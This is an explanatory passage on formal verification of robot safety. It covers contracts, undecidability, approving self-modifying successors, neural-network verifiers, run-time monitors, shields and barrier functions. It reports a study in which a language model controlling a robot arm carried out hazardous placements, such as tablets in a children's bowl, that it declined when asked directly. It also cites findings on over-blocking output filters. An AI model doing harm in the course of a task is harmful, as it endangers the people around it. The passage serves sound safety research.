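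When the fire alarm goes off, two robots are in the way of anyone trying to leave, with 20 cm of free space on either side of them. Neither robot has touched anyone, and both passive safety theorems are still true.

The assume–guarantee rule also still holds. Its last condition requires the guarantees to imply ψ, and no guarantee about collisions implies that a corridor stays open. To prove that, the robots need contracts that cover the exit.

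The problem remains if each robot guarantees that it will eventually leave the corridor, provided that the other robot eventually leaves. Two robots that stand still forever satisfy both contracts, because each contract's assumption is false. Each robot's guarantee is exactly what the other assumes, and the two guarantees together imply that the corridor clears, but the rule doesn't apply to contracts that depend on each other in a circle.

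Circular contracts can work for safety properties. In a wider corridor, each robot could promise to stay on its own side for at least one moment longer than the other has. If both start on the correct side, neither can be the first to stray, so neither ever does. This argument fails for a promise to leave the corridor eventually, because there is no first moment at which a robot has broken that promise.

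A better repair removes the circular dependency by adding a parking bay at each end of the corridor and requiring each robot to back into the bay behind it within 30 seconds of an alarm. If the bay is 10 m away and the robot reverses at 0.5 m/s, this takes just over 20 seconds. Neither requirement depends on the other robot, and if both are met, the corridor is clear of robots within 30 seconds of the alarm.

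This contract adds the assumption that the bay and the 10 m leading to it stay free. Passive safety didn't need it, because a robot can always stop where it is. In a fire, the proof therefore assumes that nobody uses the escape route during the half-minute when people are most likely to need it. But people heading for the exit come up behind one of the robots. It has to stop for them, so it can't reach its bay and they can't get past it.

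Designers can weaken the assumption by putting bays every 2 m, which shortens the reversing time to under five seconds. They must also ensure the bays are empty. A dispatcher could reserve a bay for each robot before letting it into the corridor, but this adds a component with its own contract, and φ must still exclude a cleaner leaving a trolley in a bay. Banning robots from the corridor would be simpler, if the hospital can do without deliveries there.

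Other requirements can hold for each robot but not for the whole system because quantities add up. If each of ten robots provably interrupts the ward nurse at most once an hour, together they may still interrupt her ten times an hour. Contracts can also contradict each other. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints avoid this by protecting only what is true at the start.

To prove that the robots together obey "do not harm a human", somebody would have to find every corridor, lift and nurse they share, and write contracts for how they share each one.

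### Ten robots and 10²⁰ states

A model checker could have found the blocked exit without any contracts, by searching every joint state of the two robots for one in which both are stuck. But the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots, which computer scientists call state explosion. If each robot has 100 states, ten robots have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, and a computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

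Yet by 1994 researchers had model-checked systems with 10¹²⁰ states by representing large sets of states with short formulas. In a machine with 400 on-off switches, for example, the formula "switch 1 is on" describes about 10¹²⁰ states, and a program can work with the formula without listing any of them. This works when the formulas stay short, as they often do for electronic circuits made of many copies of the same simple part. For an irregular system, the formulas may grow nearly as long as a list of the states, so a model with far fewer states can be much harder to check.

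Robots have some regularity too. If the ten robots are identical, it makes no difference which of them is in the lift and which is on the ward. Counting arrangements that differ only by swapping robots as one state reduces 10²⁰ states to about 4.3 × 10¹³, which the same computer could visit in 12 hours. This reduction no longer works if each robot has a different battery, load or set of instructions, and it does not apply to people, who are not interchangeable.

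Checking the robots in pairs takes even less computation, because there are only 45 pairs, each with 10,000 joint states. But it can miss problems that involve more than two robots. If four robots arrive at a crossing of two corridors and each waits for the one on its right to go first, all four are stuck. Any two of them alone would get through, because no two are waiting for each other. Before anyone relies on pairwise checks, someone has to prove that checking pairs is enough.

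### From software to behaviour

Theorem provers can handle programs far too large to search because they don't visit states. Russell and colleagues' main example is the seL4 kernel, which has a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The proof is many times longer than the kernel's code and took much more work to write.

Such a kernel helps with composition because nearly every contract between programs depends on it. A proof about the braking software assumes that no other program overwrites the braking software's memory. If the kernel keeps programs apart, a fault in the robot's speech software can't affect the brakes, and engineers can trust the brakes without verifying the speech software. Russell and colleagues also mention HACMS, a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA that applied formal methods to high-assurance software from the start of its design.

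This kind of guarantee covers what software does to other software, so it holds for whatever programs run on the kernel, including one that makes a robot block a fire exit. Among the proofs about robots and vehicles described so far, responsibility-sensitive safety comes closest to composing behaviour on a large scale, because its guarantee covers all road users together, but it is only about collisions. Russell and colleagues think guarantees could extend even to very large systems if the theory of combining them were well understood. They add that researchers still lack a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing designs with more complicated kinds of agents.

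### Programs that no checker can settle

Some researchers object that combining proofs of a system's parts will never be enough, because a general test for harm is mathematically impossible. Their argument begins with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

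Rice's theorem extends this to nearly all properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never outputs the letter X". It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length. If at least one program has a behavioural property and at least one doesn't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the argument to harm. Its example is a program that runs some calculation and then harms people. The program does harm if and only if the calculation finishes, so anyone who could always recognise harmful programs could also solve the halting problem. This holds for any definition of harm under which some action counts as harmful.

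In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and, if one isn't the sum of two primes, opens a safe, which is forbidden. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe.

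He also shows that running a program long enough will expose any violation of a prohibition, but no checkable set of rules can certify every program that complies. For a duty to respond eventually to every request, which he compares to Asimov's inaction clause, neither violations nor compliance can always be confirmed. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable, as it does for the duty to rescue.

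Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, pose the problem as a moral choice for a robot. A villainess who claims to have reformed has written the software for a railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software is sound, and detain her if any input would make the switch send a trolley into a group of workers. A right choice exists and the robot has all the information, but no algorithm can find it for every program she might have written.

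A time limit on the software doesn't help the guard. Englert and colleagues let the villainess promise that her program always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. She can still write it to simulate another program for as many steps as the input is long, and to misdirect the trolley if that program stops within those steps. Each run is short, but the guard has to consider inputs of every length.

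These theorems are valid, but they concern methods that must work for all programs. A robot's designers need a proof about only one program, which they wrote themselves. The proof about the corridor cart took a few sentences, and Rice's theorem didn't prevent it. Englert and colleagues also see a use for verification. They would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but they recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The villainess would then have to produce the proof, and the guard would only have to check it.

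Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent machine couldn't be restricted in this way. To be useful against epidemics and poverty, it would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input.

This argument moves too quickly from what a machine can calculate to what it can do. Mitsch and colleagues' theorem holds for any steering software, however complicated, because the robot accelerates only if it passes the distance test. The proof doesn't require simulating the steering software, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues claim that a test for harm must simulate the program. Their argument is stronger against the broad law. Engineers can put a distance test between a program and the robot's wheels because they can write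 a formula for distance, but they have no formula for harm, so they can't confine the difficult calculations behind a similar test.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that even tiny programs can be hard to analyze. One machine with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and in 2016 about 40 others still lacked a proof that they run forever. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024, with a proof checked in Coq. The halting problem is still undecidable in general, but people solved this part of it with arguments tailored to particular machines.

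### Building only what can be proved

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) turn the restriction into a design method. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction. They also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps, so that a checker can in principle examine everything the system does.

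The method works well for proving that a calculation stops. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, and so does one with twice as many layers. But the method depends on finding operations that preserve the property being proved. In the corridor example, putting two robots in one building preserves passive safety but not a clear exit. Nobody has a list of operations that preserve "does not harm a human", and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the function that determines whether an output is acceptable.

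A requirement to stop also suits robots less well than programs that only calculate. In their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that putting a model in a loop, as an agent does, can break the guarantee that it stops, and they suggest a counter that forces it into a final state. But a robot whose counter runs out in the fire-exit corridor would stop there and could block the exit. They also stress that ensuring a system always stops makes it possible to check whether it is aligned with human values, but doesn't make it aligned.

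A proof that is possible in principle may still take too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ states as a tractable limit, but checking that many at a billion states a second would take 38 million years. Pérez-Acle proves that better methods can't fully remove this problem. If programs may run for up to T steps, a checker that is right about all of them must, under mild assumptions, spend roughly T steps on at least one, which is no faster than running it.

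A checker can get around this limit by rejecting every program that it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones. eBPF, a mechanism for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, works this way. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters for language-model outputs in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They prove that if a model can produce every possible text, and no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, then a filter that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They warn that such caution can also do harm, because the blocked material may include a warning or a remedy.

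Rejection is usually a minor problem for a robot's software, because programmers can rewrite a rejected program in a form the checker accepts. Ordinary programs may rarely be hard to check anyway. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Apart from programs whose status he couldn't settle, a 128-step test exposed every unsafe one. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker and isn't typical. Random programs don't represent a robot's software well, but the result suggests that undecidability is a smaller practical obstacle than the missing definition of harm.

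### Approving a successor

A proof about a robot's software no longer applies once someone replaces the software. If people write the new version, they can redo the proof. The problem is stranger if the robot itself must decide whether to trust a more capable version.

Suppose a robot and its proposed successor both act only if they can prove, in the same formal system T, that the action harms nobody. The robot may install the successor only if it can prove that the successor will never do harm. It can prove that the successor acts only on proofs in T, but it must also prove that whatever T proves harmless really is harmless. This seems like a small extra step, because the robot already relies on T for its own decisions.

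T can't supply that step. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, appears in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) in essentially this form:

if T ⊢ (Prov(s) ⇒ s), then T ⊢ s

Here Prov(s) means that T proves the statement s. So T can prove "if T proves s, then s is true" only if T already proves s. If T could prove this implication for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "driving over the patient harms nobody". The robot could still check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, but it would then gain little from having a more capable successor.

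In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study this problem for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. One workaround is to give each successor a weaker formal system, which its predecessor can prove trustworthy. But a robot that starts ten levels up in this sequence of systems can approve only ten generations, and each can prove less than the one before. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle by changing the usual rules for knowledge and belief.

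Other remedies restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that self-reference creates a gap that only restrictions such as bounded evaluation and finite proposals can close.

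Such restrictions barely limit the hospital robot. Its successor chooses actions by applying a distance test rather than by searching for proofs. A separate checker can verify a proof that the successor's code still contains the test, even if an AI system wrote that proof. Löb's theorem poses no obstacle here because the checker never has to approve a replacement for itself.

The broad law makes this separation harder to keep. If nobody can write a test for harm, designers may want a successor that judges harm for itself, and the robot approving the successor would have to trust that judgement in cases neither has met. An update might also change the rules for accepting later updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that guarantees about one improvement mechanism must then be checked again for the next. Maintaining these guarantees over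 long sequences of updates is still an open problem for systems based on language models.

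## Proving properties of learned controllers

A robot that learns changes its own software, so its proofs can become outdated, as they can after an update. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a reply to Weld and Etzioni, addresses this problem. Her agents start with plans that a model checker has verified, adapt them while they work, and check them again after each change.

A change that looks helpful can do damage far away. Gordon gives an example from 1991, when the telephone company AT&T put its own generators on New York's overloaded power grid. This caused a local overload that cut off AT&T's power. The company's regional network broke down, the failure spread across the country, and air travel stopped.

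Gordon considers the First Law too general to implement directly. Designers first have to turn it into specific, testable properties, such as "Never delete a user's file." A model checker can easily check this property, because it only has to determine whether a plan can reach the action of deleting a file. The property is cruder than Weld and Etzioni's constraint, which let the softbot delete a file once a copy was on tape.

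Gordon's main example has three machines on another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which carries them to a lander that sends data to Earth. Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a small set of states such as "collecting" and "delivering" with rules for moving between them. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, which is a safety property. Whenever the first rover has delivered something, the lander must eventually receive something, which is a liveness property. Gordon doubts that most readers could tell from the diagrams whether the combined plan has these properties, but her model checker confirmed that it does.

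Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. It doesn't need to check the plan again. Gordon proved that removing a transition, or narrowing the conditions for it, preserves every property, because the plan already allowed every sequence of actions that remains. Other changes are riskier:

| Change to the plan | "Never do this" | "Always respond eventually" |
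|---|---|---|
| Remove or narrow a transition | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move a condition to a transition that already exists, or make the agent stay in its current state | Still holds | Needs a new check |
| Add or widen a transition, or move a condition to a new one that leads elsewhere | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

The changes in the middle row make no new action possible, so they can't make a forbidden one possible. But they can create an endless loop, for instance if a robot now waits at a door it used to go through. Even deletion can leave a plan that allows no runs at all. Such a plan breaks no rules, so Gordon wants the learner to check that its plan isn't useless.

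For the remaining changes, she developed incremental algorithms that concentrate on the part of the plan that the change could affect. For example, if learning adds an action to an existing transition, the plan can't reach any new states, so for a "never" property only the new action needs checking. In Gordon's experiments, one of the algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. Speed matters because agents that adapt during a mission can't wait long for an answer.

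These results depend on plans with named states and actions. Many robots now learn with neural networks, which have neither. One training step may slightly change every number in the network, and no single number represents an action that a designer could delete.

### Pushing bounds through a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results, usually along with a constant. In a common design called ReLU, the neuron then replaces a negative total with zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

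Suppose a tiny network with two neurons sets the speed of the hospital cart, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

neuron 1 = max(0, d − 1)

neuron 2 = max(0, d − 2)

speed = neuron 1 − neuron 2

The requirement is that the speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s for any distance from 0 to 3 m. Testing individual distances can't prove this, because there are infinitely many. A verifier instead calculates bounds on each neuron's output over the whole range. Here, neuron 1 is between 0 and 2, and neuron 2 is between 0 and 1, so the speed must be between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

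These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. They combine the highest value of neuron 1, which occurs only at 3 m, with the lowest value of neuron 2, which occurs only at 2 m or less. The verifier can tighten them by splitting the range at 2 m, where neuron 2 switches on:

- Up to 2 m, neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 1 is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1.
- Beyond 2 m, both neurons are on, so the speed is (d − 1) − (d − 2), which is exactly 1.

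The speed therefore never exceeds 1 m/s, so the requirement holds. With a limit of 0.9 m/s, the verifier would have found a counterexample at 2 m.

Splitting makes exact answers slow to compute. Every neuron that might be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. The best tools calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, which usually avoids nearly all of these cases. But the problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), so no known method is fast in every case.

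*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows why with test networks that encode logic puzzles. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would solve all such puzzles quickly. In practice, four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

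### What the requirements cover

Many of the competition's requirements concern robustness near one input. Given an image that the network labels correctly, the verifier must prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly, perhaps by 1/255 of the brightness range. One set of problems applies this to indoor robots whose cameras may shift. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the permitted shifts are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

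A proof of this kind covers one image and images that differ from it only slightly. It doesn't show that the network will recognise the same object from the other side of the room.

The requirements for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, cover larger regions. The system uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five turning advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A requirement might be that "no turn needed" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

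Researchers wrote ten requirements for these networks. Some apply to every network, so checking them all means solving 186 separate problems. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the requirement held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

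ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are the quantities that matter for safety. A household robot's network takes in pixels and joint angles and produces motor commands. Suppose the robot hands someone a mug of cold tea, and later hands her an identical mug of boiling water in the same way. The pixels, joint angles and commands could all be the same, but only the second drink would scald her. No formula about the network's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two cases, so no such formula can express "harms no one".

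The designers could treat every mug as hot, but writing a formula that identifies images of mugs is as hard as writing one that identifies images of children. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) reports that no automated checker can yet translate what a robot sees into formal requirements. The researchers checked their robot's generated plans by hand.

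A controller that uses a camera can be verified over a few numbers instead of a whole image if a second network generates the image from those numbers. Researchers did this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Their image generator has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems about the combined network. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so relying on them means assuming that the real camera never produces any others.

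### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered the 2026 neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. A tool called α,β-CROWN won in 2026, and Vibecheck came a close second. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI system wrote most of the code from instructions in plain language.

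The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 robustness problems about it, in which anywhere from one to all 150,528 of the numbers that make up an image could change slightly.

Factors other than size can make a network hard to verify. The organisers also set 60 problems about classifiers of small images, including many that α,β-CROWN had previously solved slowly or not at all, and it solved 38 of the 60. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems about networks that recognise traffic signs, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

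Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One of the small-image classifiers was trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel. It labelled 57% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the test images that the label would stay correct under such changes.

The verifiers are also less trustworthy than KeYmaera X, whose proofs are checked by a small core. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished prototype accounted for most of these errors, but the winner also made one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. Many of the tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network that only just meets its requirement in exact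 arithmetic may violate it when it runs.

### Fifty decisions in a row

Each action a robot takes changes its next sensor readings, so a proof about a single decision isn't enough. A closed-loop proof covers the network and the machine together. The verifier starts with all the situations the robot might be in, bounds the network's possible commands, works out which situations those commands could lead to, and repeats the process from there.

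Sasaki and colleagues report on a friendly competition for such proofs, in which four tools tackled 12 problems. In one problem, a network controls the speed of a car following another. Both cars are travelling at 30 to 32 m/s, 79 to 100 m apart, when the car in front slows down. The network has five layers of 20 neurons, or roughly 1,800 parameters, and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The task is to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance, about 52 m at 30 m/s, for five seconds after the front car starts to slow down.

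This covers 50 decisions, while the theorem about ground robots covers any number. The time limit helps because errors build up. At every step, the verifier encloses the possible situations in a shape that is slightly too large, then starts the next step from that shape. If each step makes the enclosure 5% wider than it should be, the result is about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and about 17,000 times after 200.

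Another problem concerns VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It uses nine networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given a second earlier, and each has 100 hidden neurons. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and level and that the pilot follows the advice, so even this proof depends on what a person does.

Verifiers need an invariant to remove the time limit. Mitsch and colleagues had to find theirs themselves, but training a neural network can now suggest one. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes networks trained as barrier functions. A barrier function is negative in safe states, and the machine's movements can never make it positive. Training checks only a sample of states, so a verifier has to check the rest. In the 2026 neural-network competition, three tools solved all 12 problems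 about learned safety certificates of this general kind, proving six and refuting six. Each machine's state consisted of two to six numbers, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

According to the survey, methods that propagate sets through a controller have worked mainly in small simulations, such as those of quadrotors and simplified cars. They also need a highly accurate model of how the machine moves.

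### The size of current robot models

General-purpose robots increasingly use vision-language-action models. These take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the cups in the dishwasher", and produce the robot's movements. They are far larger than any network in either competition:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement in the competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cruise control | About 1,800 | Keeps a safe distance for five seconds |
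| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | Gives suitable advice for whole ranges of inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Keep the same label if pixels change by 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Keeps the same label if chosen pixels change slightly |
| GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia | 3 billion | None |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion | None |

GR00T N1.7 is about 22 times the size of VGGNet16, and the model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) is 4,000 times the size of VGGNet16. The closed-loop proofs are a fairer comparison for a robot, because VGGNet16 only labels images. GR00T N1.7 has well over a million times as many parameters as the cruise control in those proofs.

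Vision-language-action models are also harder to verify because they build on transformers, the design behind current language models, rather than on simpler networks. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to suit the verifiers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a larger transformer, the early language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and tries to certify that tiny changes to the input don't change the model's next word. The method doesn't give a strict proof, because it relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment after a smaller one had produced false certificates.

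Papers about robot models also use "verification" in another sense. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), the "verifier" is another neural network that scores how well possible actions match an instruction, so that the robot can choose the best one. This may help the robot follow instructions, but it doesn't prove anything about how the robot will behave.

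Some robots may soon use even larger models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition for simulated household robots. The entry used a trained robot model called π0.5 for most tasks and an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, for 14 others. A verifier needs a network's weights, but companies such as OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading models.

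Faster verifiers would close only part of this gap. If a tool could handle three billion parameters, engineers could use it to prove that a small change to one camera image barely affects the movement of a robot's arm. They still couldn't use it to check whether that movement would hurt anyone. They would also face Gordon's problem, because many developers retrain π0.5 for their own tasks. Each retrained version is a new network, and her theorems about deleted transitions don't establish which properties still hold. In the meantime, engineers can put a verified monitor between the unverified network and the motors.

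## Checking each action while the robot runs

A run-time monitor checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. The controller can be a neural network of any size, because the proof covers only the monitor and the way the robot moves. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes monitoring as, in a sense, the most lightweight way to add formal methods to a design. Engineers leave the controller as it is, and the monitor lets the robot shut down or switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. Monitoring helps only if a safe mode exists and the monitor detects the problem in time.

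### Switching to a verified fallback

The simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple verified one. A verified switch selects which one controls the robot.

Suppose a neural network drives the hospital robot from the stopping-distance example, and the fallback is full braking. The robot is moving at 1 m/s, and a person may approach at 1.6 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, the robot goes through these steps:

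1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The switch calculates the gap that would remain 0.1 seconds later if the robot followed the proposal and the person walked straight at it.
3. If that gap would still leave room to brake, the proposal goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the robot brakes.

A proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² passes only if the person is more than 1.45 m away, while a proposal to hold the same speed requires only 1.31 m. The proof is essentially the same as the one for ground robots, because every accepted proposal leaves enough room to brake.

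Engineers don't have to write such a switch by hand. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes ModelPlex, a tool in the KeYmaera X family that automatically derives monitors from such models. Earlier researchers used these monitors to restrict learning agents to provably safe actions.

Braking is a good fallback for a cart that must not run into anyone, but a cart that brakes in a fire exit could block people's escape. A rehabilitation robot can't safely switch off while it is holding a patient upright. For "do not harm a human", engineers would need a fallback that harms nobody, whatever situation the network's actions have put the robot in.

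### Computing a shield

If engineers can't think of a suitable fallback, software may be able to compute one. From a requirement in temporal logic and a model of the environment, software can build a monitor called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. A program learns to operate the valve in a way that saves energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

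The software treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the environment can set any water level that the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The software first marks as lost every state that breaks the requirement. It then also marks as lost every state in which each of the controller's choices could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are winning, and the shield permits an action only if it leads to one of them whatever the environment does next.

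The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and any level above 99 counts as too full in the model. A monitor that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 95 litres, and the wear rule would then hold it open until the tank overflowed.

From every winning state, at least one action leads to another winning state, so the shield can always permit at least one action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could make that action lead to a violation. The amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the requirement and the model, not on how complicated the learning program is.

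The guarantee holds only if the system starts in a winning state, and some systems have none. A tank that held only 5 litres would have no shield, because opening the valve for three seconds could overflow it from any level, and leaving the valve shut could let it run dry.

The model must also include everything the environment can do. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres a second flow out, the shield may act too late. In the game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the controller, so the proof does not cover what happens afterwards.

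These shields enforce only safety properties. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to a wider class of requirements that includes liveness properties.

### Slowing down near a boundary

The tank's shield chooses between two actions, but a robot's speed can take any value in a range. Control barrier functions suit this kind of problem. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every command to satisfy

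dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α (alpha) is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The inequality limits how fast the robot may use up its margin of safety. When h is large, h may fall quickly, and when h reaches zero, it may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, a robot that starts in a safe state and obeys the inequality never leaves the safe states.

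Suppose the hospital robot is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away from it. The distance to the wall is d, and for now the robot can change its speed u instantly. Then h = d − 0.5, and h falls at the rate u. If α(h) is simply h, with time in seconds, the inequality becomes

u ≤ d − 0.5

A filter between the network and the motors replaces each command with the nearest one that satisfies this. If the network always requests 1.2 m/s, the robot does the following:

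| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | Drives at 1.2 m/s, as requested |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Slows to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Creeps forward at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m/s | Backs away at 0.1 m/s |

The last row can occur only if something, such as a sensor error, has already put the robot too close. The inequality then requires the robot to move back towards safety. Some earlier versions of the method required that h never fall, which would have stopped the robot from approaching the wall at all.

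A real robot can't change its speed instantly, so h has to account for its speed, v. If the robot can brake at 2 m/s², a suitable choice is h = d − 0.5 − v²/4. The last term is the braking distance, which also appeared in the invariant for ground robots. Full braking then satisfies the inequality in every safe state. But if a wet floor halves the braking, this is no longer true. At 1 m/s and 0.75 m from the wall, h is zero, and no available command satisfies the inequality. Even with full braking, the robot will stop 0.25 m from the wall.

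A robot that must stay 0.5 m from people has to retreat when someone keeps walking towards it, and if there is a wall behind it, it has no safe action left. No filter can fix this, so engineers have to weaken the requirement, for example to passive safety.

Ames and colleagues list uses of barrier functions in cars, quadrotors and walking robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on an F-16 jet. In all of these, the inequality applies only to the quantities in h. The distance test and the shield for water levels are limited in the same way. If the distance sensor misses a glass door, the filter will let the robot drive into it. For broader rules, the monitor would also need information about what is in a cup and who might drink from it.

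### A safe movement with a harmful result

Limits on a robot's movement don't take into account what it is moving. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a small robot arm through a program whose safety checks only limit how fast and how far the arm moves. The instructions included putting a knife in a toy basket, unlabelled vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl, and chocolate, which is toxic to cats, on a cat's platter. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four, three with the tablets and one with the chocolate. The other 11 failed because of clumsiness rather than caution.

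Grover then tested a simple safeguard in which the same model is asked, before the arm moves, whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. This suggests that the model could recognise the hazards but that nothing in the control program prompted it to consider them. The evidence is thin, though, because Grover tested the check on recorded images instead of a moving robot, and the hazards were obvious from the words of the instructions. In addition, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%.

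The safeguard is still a language model's judgement. Other researchers have tried to use such judgements only to choose the constraints, and to enforce those constraints mathematically.

### Keeping water away from a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a robot arm that enforces rules such as "do not carry water over a laptop". Vision software first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images and labels each object. The system then asks a language model, GPT-4o, about one combination of objects and positions at a time, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. It asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. The questions cover 12 spatial relationships, including "above", "under" and "around".

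If the language model labels "above" as unsafe, the software stretches the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach, creating a forbidden column over the laptop. A barrier function is negative inside the column and positive outside it, and the filter, which runs 45 times a second, adjusts each command to keep the arm's hand out. If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead, the language model does not label "above" as unsafe, so there is no column.

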